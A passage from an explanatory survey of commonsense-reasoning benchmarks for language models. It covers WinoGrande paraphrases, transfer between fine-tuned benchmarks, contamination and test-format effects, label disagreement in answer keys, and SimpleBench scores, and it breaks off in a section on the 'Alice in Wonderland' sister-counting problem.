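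They also paraphrased 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public, and 100 of the original Winograd sentences, many of which are in common training collections. The ten main models' average score fell from 68% to 59% on the WinoGrande questions, almost exactly as it had on the validation set, and from 82% to 58% on the Winograd sentences. Memorization may well have inflated the scores on the original Winograd sentences, but so could their easier clues. For WinoGrande, there is fairly strong evidence that memorized copies were not the main cause of the drop, although a search for exact copies would miss reworded ones.

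Scores may also have fallen because the new sentences are harder to read. The gap had to come at the end, which produced many constructions like "the one who was late was ___", and Gevers and colleagues admit that some sound less natural than the originals. They argue that a robust model should cope with such variations. People usually can, but without a human score on the paraphrases, nobody knows how much people's scores would fall too.

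The scoring changed as well, and this may matter more. In the original version, the evaluator puts each name in the gap and adds up the log-probabilities of the words that follow it. With the gap at the end, no words follow, so the evaluator adds up those of the option itself:

original: score(option) = Σ log P(token after the gap | earlier text, including the option)

paraphrase: score(option) = Σ log P(token of the option | earlier text)

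The original version scores both options on the same words, such as "had less time to get ready for school". A model's preference for the name "Robert" over "Samuel" therefore affects the score directly only in the paraphrase. Length also matters in the paraphrase because the evaluator does not correct for it, so "toy" has an advantage over "baby bottle". A model with a strong preference of this kind gives the same answer to both twins, which pulls its accuracy toward 50% even if its knowledge is unchanged.

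Gevers and colleagues consider the new scoring better, because an option can score higher under the old method just by making the rest of the sentence sound natural. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of the paraphrase and the scoring, and they plan to test the paraphrased sentences with the old scoring. Another way to keep the scoring constant would be to show models both options and have them write their choice, for both the original and the paraphrased sentences.

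Until someone runs such a test, the results in *WinoWhat* don't fully support its suggestion that models rely on artifacts or memorization instead of reasoning. They do show that a WinoGrande score has limited external validity for these models, since a model that scores 69% on one version may score only 58% on another. This difference doesn't establish whether the paraphrased scores better predict performance on other tasks.

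### Scores since 2019

Models reached the human level on WinoGrande without the 118,000 training questions that its designers had thought necessary. Kocijan and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model, UNICORN, that scored 91.2%, in their view "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a table of published results, lists another fine-tuned model, ST-MoE-32B, at 96.1%, above the human score of 94%. It also lists Claude 3 Opus at 88.5% and GPT-4 at 87.5%, both given five solved examples.

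Some newer models score lower. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports zero-shot scores of 78.9%, 79.5% and 81.5% for three large base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored highest. In *Think Twice* (October 2026), sixteen small base models scored between 61% and 71%.

ST-MoE-32B scored almost 15 points higher than DeepSeek's much newer model, but it had been trained on WinoGrande's own questions, while DeepSeek's model was given no examples. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that ST-MoE-32B has more common sense.

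## Training on one commonsense benchmark and testing on another

A model trained on WinoGrande's questions, like ST-MoE-32B, may have learned common sense or only how to answer WinoGrande. One way to find out is to test such a model on a different commonsense benchmark, since people with common sense don't need separate practice for each one. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, ran this experiment with five benchmarks. One was HellaSwag, and the others were:

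- aNLI, which gives the beginning and end of a small story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one item, Jim is working on a project and then luckily finds "it" on a nearby shelf. The better explanation is that something was missing, and the worse one is that he needed a certain animal.
- PIQA, which gives a practical goal and two ways to reach it, such as removing soap scum from a shower door with dryer sheets or with bed sheets. The goals come from a website of instructions for everyday tasks.
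- Social IQA, which asks about people's motives, feelings and next steps, with three options. One question asks why Aubrey stopped for gas and snacks before a drive.
- CycIC, which covers time, places, objects and events, with five options. Some questions need a little logic. In one, Rob honoured Will and Cliff maligned him, and the model has to say who made Will happy. Three of the five options are names that the question never mentions.

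Kejriwal and Shen took a publicly available system based on RoBERTa and fine-tuned it on each benchmark separately. They then tested each of the five resulting models on all five benchmarks, using the development questions because the test answers were not public. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
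| HellaSwag | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQA | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

On every benchmark, the model trained on that benchmark did best, and all the differences were statistically significant.

### How much the models lost

Kejriwal and Shen measured the fall as a share of the original accuracy:

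performance loss = (accuracy after training on the same benchmark − accuracy after training on another) / accuracy after training on the same benchmark

Accuracy on HellaSwag is 83.5% after training on HellaSwag and 49.0% after training on CycIC, a relative loss of 41%. Accuracy on PIQA is 75.6% after training on PIQA and 62.8% after training on CycIC, a relative loss of only 17%.

The formula makes the loss on PIQA look much smaller than the loss on HellaSwag, partly because it ignores chance. A model that only guessed would still score 50% on PIQA, which the formula would count as a loss of 34%. On HellaSwag, it would count guessing as a loss of 70%. The model trained on CycIC lost 50% of the margin over chance on PIQA (12.8 of 25.6 points) and 59% on HellaSwag (34.5 of 58.5 points).

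The next table applies both measures to the whole experiment, averaging over the four models trained on other benchmarks:

| Tested on | Average performance loss | Average share of the margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 10% | 30% |
| aNLI | 18% | 47% |
| HellaSwag | 32% | 46% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 59% |
| CycIC | 48% | 64% |

PIQA still has the smallest loss and CycIC the largest, but the apparent advantage of aNLI over HellaSwag disappears.

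### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar test

Kejriwal and Shen conclude that the models were not generalizing, most plausibly because of some bias in the datasets. A model that scored 81.1% on CycIC could get less than half of HellaSwag right. The experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned score had little external validity, but weaker evidence that the models lacked common sense.

Fine-tuning teaches a model what counts as a right answer on a particular benchmark, and this differs between benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a person wrote the right ending and a program wrote most of the wrong ones. In PIQA, people wrote both solutions, and the right one is the one that works. A model that has learned to look for signs of machine-written text may know plenty about the subject of a PIQA question, such as soap scum, and still look for the wrong thing.

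The training sets also differed in size, with about 170,000 questions in aNLI and about 6,600 in CycIC. The model trained on CycIC did worst on all four of the other benchmarks. But size cannot be the only factor, because the model trained on Social IQA did better on CycIC than the model trained on aNLI, which has five times as many questions.

Kejriwal and Shen considered whether the number of options explained the losses. They rejected this explanation because Social IQA, with three options, had a higher loss than HellaSwag, with four. Social IQA's loss is still higher after correcting for chance, but the number of options is only one part of a test's format.

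They also found that when all four models trained on other benchmarks got an aNLI or PIQA question wrong, the models chose the same wrong answer. They suggest that the options in these two benchmarks may be biased. But each question has only two options, so models that all get it wrong must choose the same answer.

The models also kept much of their ability. After training only on Social IQA's questions about people, the system scored 60.4% on HellaSwag, where guessing earns 25%. Some of that score probably came from knowledge RoBERTa already had from its original training text, and some may have come from a general preference for ordinary-sounding sentences.

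### Training on several benchmarks

If each benchmark taught only its own peculiarities, training on others first should not help. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, found that it did help, a little. RAINBOW is their name for a set of six benchmarks: aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA, WinoGrande and CosmosQA, which asks about short everyday narratives. They trained T5, a language model from Google, on five of them together and then on the sixth alone. For comparison, they replaced the five with GLUE, a collection of general language tests. The table shows accuracy in percent for the version with 770 million parameters:

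| Tested on | Trained on this benchmark only | GLUE first | Other five first |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 77.8 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| CosmosQA | 81.9 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| HellaSwag | 82.8 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| PIQA | 80.2 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Social IQA | 73.8 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| WinoGrande | 77.0 | 77.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain from the other five benchmarks was 1.4 points. Each gain is small, but there was one in all six cases, and GLUE helped less every time.

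The benefit was larger when training questions were scarce. On CommonsenseQA, a model trained on about 5,000 of its questions and on RAINBOW at the same time was as accurate as a model trained on about 10,000 of its questions alone. A model that trained on GLUE instead of RAINBOW needed more than 10,000 to reach the same accuracy.

So something does carry over between commonsense benchmarks, but it may not be common sense. All six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and all but CosmosQA were built with some form of adversarial filtering, so training on one may teach a model test-taking habits that work on another. Lourie and colleagues also point out that T5 had already trained on GLUE, which left it less to learn from training on it again.

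Another of their results suggests that format matters. They trained T5 on two large databases of everyday facts, which contain the kind of knowledge the benchmarks are supposed to test, but not as multiple-choice questions. This made little difference. However, they used a weaker training method for that comparison, so the result doesn't show that facts are useless to a model.

These results are also compatible with Kejriwal and Shen's. In the table above, the model always finished by training on the target benchmark, so it could learn what counted as a right answer there. Both experiments are consistent with a model that has some transferable knowledge but needs practice with each test to apply it.

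Lourie and colleagues used the same approach to train UNICORN, a model with 11 billion parameters. It scored 93.9% on HellaSwag and 90.1% on PIQA, both records at the time.

### Large models without fine-tuning

GPT-3 and its successors can answer a benchmark's questions zero-shot, so a high zero-shot score can't come from fine-tuning on that benchmark's training set. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022) asked how much of such a score depends on the question. They tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model introduced in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021).

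Li and colleagues scored each answer option by its log-likelihood, averaged over tokens. They compared each result with an answer-only baseline, a partial-input test in which the model scores the options without the question. Gopher was not trained on these shortened items, so it could rely only on patterns it had already learned from ordinary text.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The fourth column gives the share of Gopher's gain over guessing that it achieved without the question.

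| Benchmark | Answer only | Zero-shot | Share without the question | With 64 solved examples | UNICORN (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 79.1 | 59% | 79.3 | 93.9 |
| PIQA | 73.2 | 80.5 | 76% | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| Social IQA | 36.3 | 50.2 | 18% | 57.5 | 83.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50.8 | 71.1 | 4% | 74.6 | 91.3 |

Gopher's score on PIQA is almost the same as the 73.5% RoBERTa scored after training on PIQA's solutions without the goals, but Gopher had no training on PIQA. The clue in the solutions is therefore probably not just a quirk of the people who wrote them. Many of the wrong solutions are unlikely things to do whatever the goal is, such as gluing wine bottles into a picture frame. Rejecting them may take some common sense, as with SWAG's absurd endings.

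Li and colleagues also tested five smaller versions of Gopher, the smallest with 44 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the zero-shot score on PIQA rose by 17.9 points and the answer-only score by 13.0. Most of the rise therefore appeared even when the models weren't shown the goal, so the zero-shot scores alone would overstate how much better larger models had become at connecting methods to goals. On WinoGrande, by contrast, the zero-shot score rose by almost 20 points and the answer-only score by about two.

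They recommend looking at the gap between the two scores. As with other partial-input tests, a small gap doesn't prove that the model ignored the question. A low answer-only score rules out only clues in the answer text. It would not reveal word associations between the two halves of a WinoGrande sentence.

Choices about scoring and wording mattered more than one might expect. For the version of Gopher with seven billion parameters, the best and worst choices gave 70.5% and 50.8% on HellaSwag, and 78.7% and 62.5% on PIQA. On WinoGrande the range was only 2.3 points. One of the scoring methods they tried builds the answer-only baseline into the score:

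score(option) = log P(option | question) − log P(option)

An option gains from this only if the question makes it more likely than it was before.

Li and colleagues' forecast is out of date. They extrapolated from Gopher models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion on the other three benchmarks. A few months later, GPT-4 almost matched people on HellaSwag. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but training methods had also changed, and an extrapolation from size alone doesn't account for that.

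### Copies of the questions

Even in a zero-shot test, the model's training text may have included the test questions, the articles they came from, thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or a lot of writing about the same subjects. Each makes the test less new to the model, and researchers have used different methods to check for them.

Developers have the training text, so they can search it directly for copies of test questions. Before training Gopher, Rae and colleagues removed documents very similar to test questions, at least for benchmarks that existed by November 2020. Others leave the documents in and compare scores on questions with and without a match. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) reports that models generally did better on Winograd-style questions that overlapped heavily with their training text, but notes that those questions may just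 have been easier.

Meta published a similar analysis in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It counted a question as contaminated if enough of its tokens belonged to eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training text. By this measure, about 85% of HellaSwag was contaminated, along with 63% of Social IQA, 55% of PIQA and 6% of WinoGrande. Meta then estimated how much contamination raised the scores by comparing the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the uncontaminated questions. The difference was between 14 and 15 points on HellaSwag, about 8 on PIQA, 2 to 3 on Social IQA and practically zero on WinoGrande.

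If 85% of the questions raise the total by 14.5 points, accuracy on them must be about 17 points higher than on the rest. Memory may well account for some of this, but there are two reasons to think the estimate is high. Meta chose the threshold for "enough" separately for each benchmark, picking the value that showed the largest significant gain. The clean questions may also be harder, because HellaSwag's WikiHow passages are more likely to match than its video captions, on which models score lower anyway.

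Searches of this kind can find copied text, including the source of a passage when the question about it never appeared online. They miss reworded questions, and a match doesn't show that the model memorized the text. Outside researchers can't run them for most commercial models because they don't have access to the training text.

### Practice for the format

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began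 to describe such practices. To separate the effect of date from that of computing power, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *c* is the point at which models start to do better than chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation.

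With log-likelihood scoring, the usual method for HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers instead listed all four endings with each question and had the models choose one, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU, a test of world knowledge where their advantage was about seven points.

Finally, they fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The older models then caught up on HellaSwag, leaving no significant difference between the groups. Much of the newer models' lead had come from being better at choosing among listed options.

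The extra training only had to resemble the task of answering multiple-choice questions, not HellaSwag closely, so general practice with a format can raise a score by many points. This is also relevant to Kejriwal and Shen's experiment.

The method can detect unequal preparation even when nobody knows what was in the training text, but it misses preparation or contamination that helped both groups equally. It also requires a large set of suitable questions and permission to fine-tune the models. Newer models may still have more common sense than older ones, because the equation compares models trained with the same amount of computation, and scores still rose with computation after the adjustment. Models trained with more computation may have learned more about the everyday world.

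### Familiar words

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, measured a much looser kind of familiarity, namely how common a benchmark's words are in the training text. They trained small models from scratch on different collections of web text and calculated the cross-entropy between each collection and each benchmark:

H = −Σ P_benchmark(w) × log P_training(w)

H is the negative sum, over all words in the benchmark, of each word's share of the benchmark times the logarithm of its share of the training text. A lower H means a closer match. If each word in a tiny benchmark makes up one in 1,000 words of the training text, H is about 10, using base-2 logarithms. If each word is half as common in the training text, H is about 11.

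The table compares models with 400 million parameters trained on five samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each collection, except OpenWebText, which was only large enough for one. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value. ARC Easy is the easier part of the ARC science questions.

| Training text | PIQA: cross-entropy | PIQA: accuracy | ARC Easy: cross-entropy | ARC Easy: accuracy |
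|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.39 | 67.5% | 11.65 | 46.4% |
| DCLM | 11.49 | 66.4% | 11.55 | 50.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.62 | 65.6% | 11.19 | 56.4% |
| OpenWebText | 11.79 | 61.9% | 11.75 | 43.0% |

On both benchmarks, scores were higher when the training text matched the benchmark more closely. The educational text gave the best scores on school science, and the older, more general C4 collection gave the best scores on PIQA. The collections ranked in the same order on HellaSwag as on PIQA, though the differences were only about one point. A developer could therefore raise a commonsense score slightly by choosing different web pages, without changing the model's design or size.

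Chung and Kim conclude that benchmark scores often reflect how well the training text matches the test "rather than abstract generalization". Their evidence for the match is good, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. Text that often uses PIQA's words is probably also about kitchens, tools and repairs, and a model could learn real facts about them from it. Word overlap would predict the score equally well whether the model had learned those facts or only which words go together.

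They also found that models scored higher when trained on more text from the same collection, which leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. They attribute this to the models seeing the benchmark's words more often. But three times as much text also contains more examples of how objects behave, which could have raised the scores too.

The measure did not explain scores on tests of grammar and mathematics, and it showed no consistent relationship with accuracy across the languages of Global PIQA. Chung and Kim warn that it doesn't measure difficulty, since ARC's easy and hard questions have similar values. It is also almost unaffected by contamination, because it ignores word order and because a few million words of copied test questions would hardly change the word frequencies in a collection of 60 billion tokens.

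## Human disagreement about the correct answers

The answer key for a commonsense question usually gives the answer the question's writer had in mind, which a few paid workers have sometimes checked. No one can look up in a reference book whether that answer is right. When people disagree about a question, the key gives only one side's answer.

Davis, who wrote most of the original Winograd schemas, published a survey of commonsense benchmarks in 2023. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), he examined 139 of them and found inconsistent labels, narrow coverage and unclear definitions of what they measure. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) also cite his criticism that benchmark builders rely on a single answer key, although the people who supply the answers can disagree widely.

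Some answers in benchmark keys are plainly wrong. ToMi tests reasoning about what the characters in a story believe, and *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) found that its key contradicted the story in 50 of 600 questions. Sensible people disagree about the answers to other questions. For example, ComVE, a benchmark of plausible and implausible sentences, includes "a dog plays volleyball". Some people who have seen a dog with a ball call that plausible, and others don't.

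### Ratings that contradict the key

Palta and colleagues (2024) looked for doubtful official answers in 250 questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. They had people rate how plausible each answer option was, then compared the official answer with the option rated highest on average. Mousavi and colleagues report that over 22% of the questions were problematic. Many of the questions whose ratings contradicted the official answer were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Language models had low and widely varying scores on these questions.

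This doesn't mean that 22% of the keys are wrong. If that were true of Social IQA, people who chose the most plausible option would score about 78%, but the reported human score on its development questions is 87%. Rating options separately is a different task from choosing between them, and when two options have nearly the same average rating, which one ranks higher can be due to chance. Palta and colleagues found that people were less likely to agree on the best answer in these cases.

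An automatic check gives a similar figure for CommonsenseQA. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used a classifier based on GPT-4o-mini, which flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA questions as unclear or as having unclear options, compared with 2.8% for MMLU, the test of world knowledge. These flags only mark candidates for human review. The same paper used another automatic method to find 30 suspicious questions in several benchmarks, and human reviewers kept only nine as possible faults.

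### How much the labels vary

Kejriwal and colleagues measured disagreement directly by collecting new labels. They took 2,000 ComVE sentences and had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge each one as plausible or implausible. They then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement, using both the workers' majority answer and ComVE's official key:

| Workers' votes | Sentences | ChatGPT, majority answer as key | ChatGPT, official key |
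|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 (62%) | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 497 (25%) | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 254 (13%) | 70% | 76% |

Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness. If every sentence had a clear answer and each worker independently got 10% of them wrong, about 59% of the votes would be unanimous, 33% would split 4 to 1, and 8% would split 3 to 2. In fact, 13% split 3 to 2, so people probably do disagree about some of the sentences.

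The workers also had a harder task than the models usually do. ComVE normally presents sentences in pairs, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and asks which is more plausible, but the workers saw one sentence at a time. Someone who hesitates over a sentence about a dog playing volleyball might have no trouble when they can compare it with the alternative.

ChatGPT may have scored lower on the contested sentences because the answer key is doubtful or because the sentences are harder. Changing the key moved its score by four points in one group and by six points in the opposite direction in another. Its overall score, weighted by group size, would be between 90% and 91% with either key. The changes might not cancel out for another model.

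Kejriwal and colleagues also had six people label a second benchmark, TG-CSR, which covers situations such as camping and dental cleaning. They distinguish level noise, which arises when some people say "true" more often than others, from pattern noise, which arises when particular questions divide people. They measured level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. For pattern noise, they calculated the standard deviation of the labels for each question, then the standard deviation of those figures across questions. In the true-or-false version, level noise was between 0.02 and 0.05, while pattern noise was between 0.22 and 0.23. The annotators said "true" about equally often, but they disagreed about specific questions.

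The paper concludes that a gap of 3–5 points between two systems doesn't necessarily show that one is better. Its evidence is that each annotator's accuracy, scored against a key supplied by the other five, had a margin of error of about that size. But each TG-CSR dataset has only 224 to 340 questions, and a score of 90% on 300 questions has a margin of error of 3.4 points even if the key is perfect, so most of the margin comes from the number of questions. A stronger argument in the paper is that one system can beat another under one reasonable key and lose under a different one. Ordinary significance tests can't detect this, because they treat the key as fixed.

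### Flawed questions in Social IQA

Mousavi and colleagues had two researchers review each of the 1,954 development questions in Social IQA, with a senior researcher supervising. They judged 576 questions (29.5%) to be flawed:

- 85 had structural faults, such as duplicate entries or broken grammar.
- 361 had faults of meaning, such as an action attributed to the wrong person or a context so vague that several answers were equally plausible.
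- 130 had options that didn't fit how people normally behave or speak.

They tested five models on all the questions and on the 1,378 that remained. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, and rounding could shift its figures by up to three points.

| Model | All questions | Sound questions | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | about 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | about 49% |
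| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71% | 79% | about 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | about 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | about 51% |

Every model scored higher on the sound questions. Faulty answer keys in the flawed questions could explain this, but the researchers also used suspicious model errors to look for possible faults. If that made them more likely to reject questions the models had got wrong, it would have raised the scores by itself.

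A flawed question can still have a usable answer key. The models matched the key on 39–59% of the flawed questions, while random guessing would match it on 33%. The highest achievable score on Social IQA is therefore well above 70.5%, the share of questions without flaws.

GPT-4 scored one point higher than o1 on the full set of questions and two points lower on the sound ones. Neither gap is clearly larger than sampling error, so the data don't establish which model was better. They do show that flawed questions can change which of two close models ranks higher, because GPT-4's answers to those questions matched the answer key about eight percentage points more often than o1's. Mousavi and colleagues write that o1's 92% on the sound questions surpasses human accuracy, but the human score of 87% is for the full set, and people would probably also do better on the sound questions.

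Scores were unstable even after the cleaning. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each sound question, and all five models' scores changed noticeably between versions. The researchers interpret these changes as evidence that high scores reflect familiar wording instead of reasoning. However, they checked only 15% of the new versions by hand, so some of the others may have changed the question's meaning. Wording matters, but a model whose score moves by a few points still answers most questions correctly. The published version, *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2026), limits its conclusion to claims about social reasoning.

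### Common sense as shared belief

When people disagree about what is common sense, researchers can measure the disagreement instead of choosing a side. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts proposed a way to do this in 2024. According to *Commonsensicality*, from their laboratory, CSSLab, 2,046 people each rated 50 statements chosen at random from a set of 4,407. They said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most others would.

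The second question is there because a shared belief is of little use in conversation unless people know that others share it. The score of a statement, which Whiting and Watts call its commonsensicality, combines both:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict the majority's answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. For the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, so consensus is 2 × (0.86 − 0.5), or about 0.73. Of the 22, 21 expected most others to agree, so awareness is 0.95. Commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83.

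Only 12 of 21 people agreed with the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus score is 0.14. Even if all 21 had correctly predicted the majority answer, its commonsensicality score would be 0.38. A benchmark with a majority-vote key would mark "agree" as the right answer and give this statement the same weight as one that a larger majority agreed with.

Each person also gets a score, which is the geometric mean of their consensus and awareness. Consensus is the share of statements on which they side with the majority, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's opinion. Someone who sides with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and predicts its opinion on 45 scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%.

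Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, and demographic groups differed little in what they considered common sense. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who share whole sets of beliefs, and most of the groups they found included either few people or few beliefs. That result depends on a statistical model's predictions of how each person would have rated the thousands of statements they never saw.

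### Comparing people and language models

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements. It compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated.

Twenty-five of the models ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of people. A version of GPT-4 scored 80.6%, and Flan-T5-XXL, a much older and smaller model, scored 80.4%. Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third of people. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones from the same family, by an average of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size.

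These rankings depend heavily on the choice of statements. Aphorisms and sentences from political campaign emails make up 31% of the set. One of the campaign statements is "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats." A model may reject it because its political leaning differs from the majority's or because it avoids taking sides, rather than because it lacks everyday knowledge. Nearly all the models scored significantly higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only statements of fact or only statements about the physical world. The majority view is also that of English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in September 2022, nearly all of them in the United States. If most of them shared a false belief, a model would lose points for rejecting it.

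The study is more informative about how well models represent disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then calculated each statement's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the human figure. The best model's correlation was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13. Two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.60, even though each half provided only about a dozen ratings per statement. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even for statements that divided people, so a model can choose the majority's answer without indicating that the majority was narrow.

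Commonsensicality also did not correlate significantly with users' preferences between chatbots or with results on an existing commonsense benchmark. The comparison with user preferences included only 24 models, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

### What a rise from 93% to 96% can mean

Faulty keys matter most near the top of the scale, where few errors remain. Suppose a two-option benchmark has 100 questions, six of them contested. The old model gets 90 of the 94 sound questions right and matches the key on three of the contested ones, as a coin toss would on average. The new model could gain three points in either of these ways:

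| | Sound questions right (of 94) | Contested questions matching the key (of 6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 3 | 93% |
| New model, if it reasons better | 93 | 3 | 96% |
| New model, if it only matches the key more often | 90 | 6 | 96% |

In the second row, the model has eliminated three of its four real errors, so the three-point gain understates the improvement. In the third row, its answers to the sound questions are no better than before. It might match the contested keys because it trained on questions by the same writers, or because it had seen the answers. It might also have learned which reading most people prefer, and some would call that common sense. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

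If the six contested answers in the key were actually wrong, a model that reasoned perfectly would score only 94%, and a model that scored 96% must have given at least two of the wrong answers. Adding more questions of the same quality would reduce sampling error, but perfect reasoning would still score only 94%.

The share of questions with wrong official answers therefore matters, but estimates of it are rough. In the audit of HellaSwag, for example, Claude judged that the official answer was not the best in 3.7% of questions, which is more than the three-point gain from 93% to 96%.

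### Why a majority answer may be enough

There is a good case that benchmarks can still rank models despite this disagreement, because most everyday questions have a clear majority answer. At least four of the five workers agreed on 87% of the ComVE sentences, even without seeing the paired sentence.

Wrong keys also leave the order of models intact if they are unrelated to the models' mistakes. On a two-option test where a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with probability *a* then has an expected score of:

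expected score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × (1 − *a*)

If 5% of the benchmark's marked answers were wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 98% would score about 86% and 93%. The gap would shrink slightly, but the better model would still score higher.

Experiments with cleaned benchmarks support this view. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on original and revised benchmarks, including GoldenSwag and a version of Social IQA filtered using the audit by Mousavi and colleagues. The models' rankings stayed largely the same on both filtered versions and changed much only on WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande.

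But those models ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and faulty questions can't easily hide differences that large. The argument is weaker for two leading models a few points apart, because each may miss no more sound questions than there are questions with doubtful keys. Faulty questions can also favor one model over another, as they apparently did with GPT-4 and o1. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that questions without a stable best answer may be acceptable in training data, where noise averages out, but make poor test questions because ranking models by score assumes every label is true.

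Kejriwal and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish every label they collect as well as the final answer key. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for the questions on which people agreed, and check whether a ranking changes when the labels are combined differently. Dropping the contested questions would make scores easier to interpret, but it would shrink the test and might remove some of its hardest and most interesting questions.

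## Trick-question tests that leading models fail

Several researchers have built tests to show that models do poorly on new questions that people find easy. If the models had earned their high scores on older benchmarks by using common sense, they should do well on these questions too. A typical question has an obvious but wrong answer, and a person is supposed to see why it is wrong within seconds.

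### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists three kinds of SimpleBench question: reasoning about space and time, social intelligence, and "linguistic adversarial robustness", meaning trick questions. In an invented example of this style, a waiter stacks four plates on a tray, adds three more, and then turns the tray upside down to read a label on the bottom. The question is how many plates are now on the tray. A model that only adds would choose seven, although the plates would have fallen off.

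According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which makes it less likely to treat a question as pure arithmetic.

The human baseline is 83.7%, from nine people. The table shows how models have done since 2024:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
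| 2024 | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | People | 83.7% |

GPT-4o did hardly better than guessing, and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 10.7%, which is below chance. This suggests that something about the wrong answers leads models to choose them.

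The June record comes from Doroshenko's newsletter, and SimpleBench's own page lists the same score. The September scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit, which labels its figures as unverified.

The best model now scores 2.9 points higher than people on this test, but that lead is too small to show that models do better. According to Tabbit, the nine participants each answered 25 questions, so the human score is based on 225 answers and has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. But the human lead of more than 40 points that SimpleBench reported in 2024 has gone.

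### Counting Alice's sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around a single problem, "Alice in Wonderland". The model is told how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has, and must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

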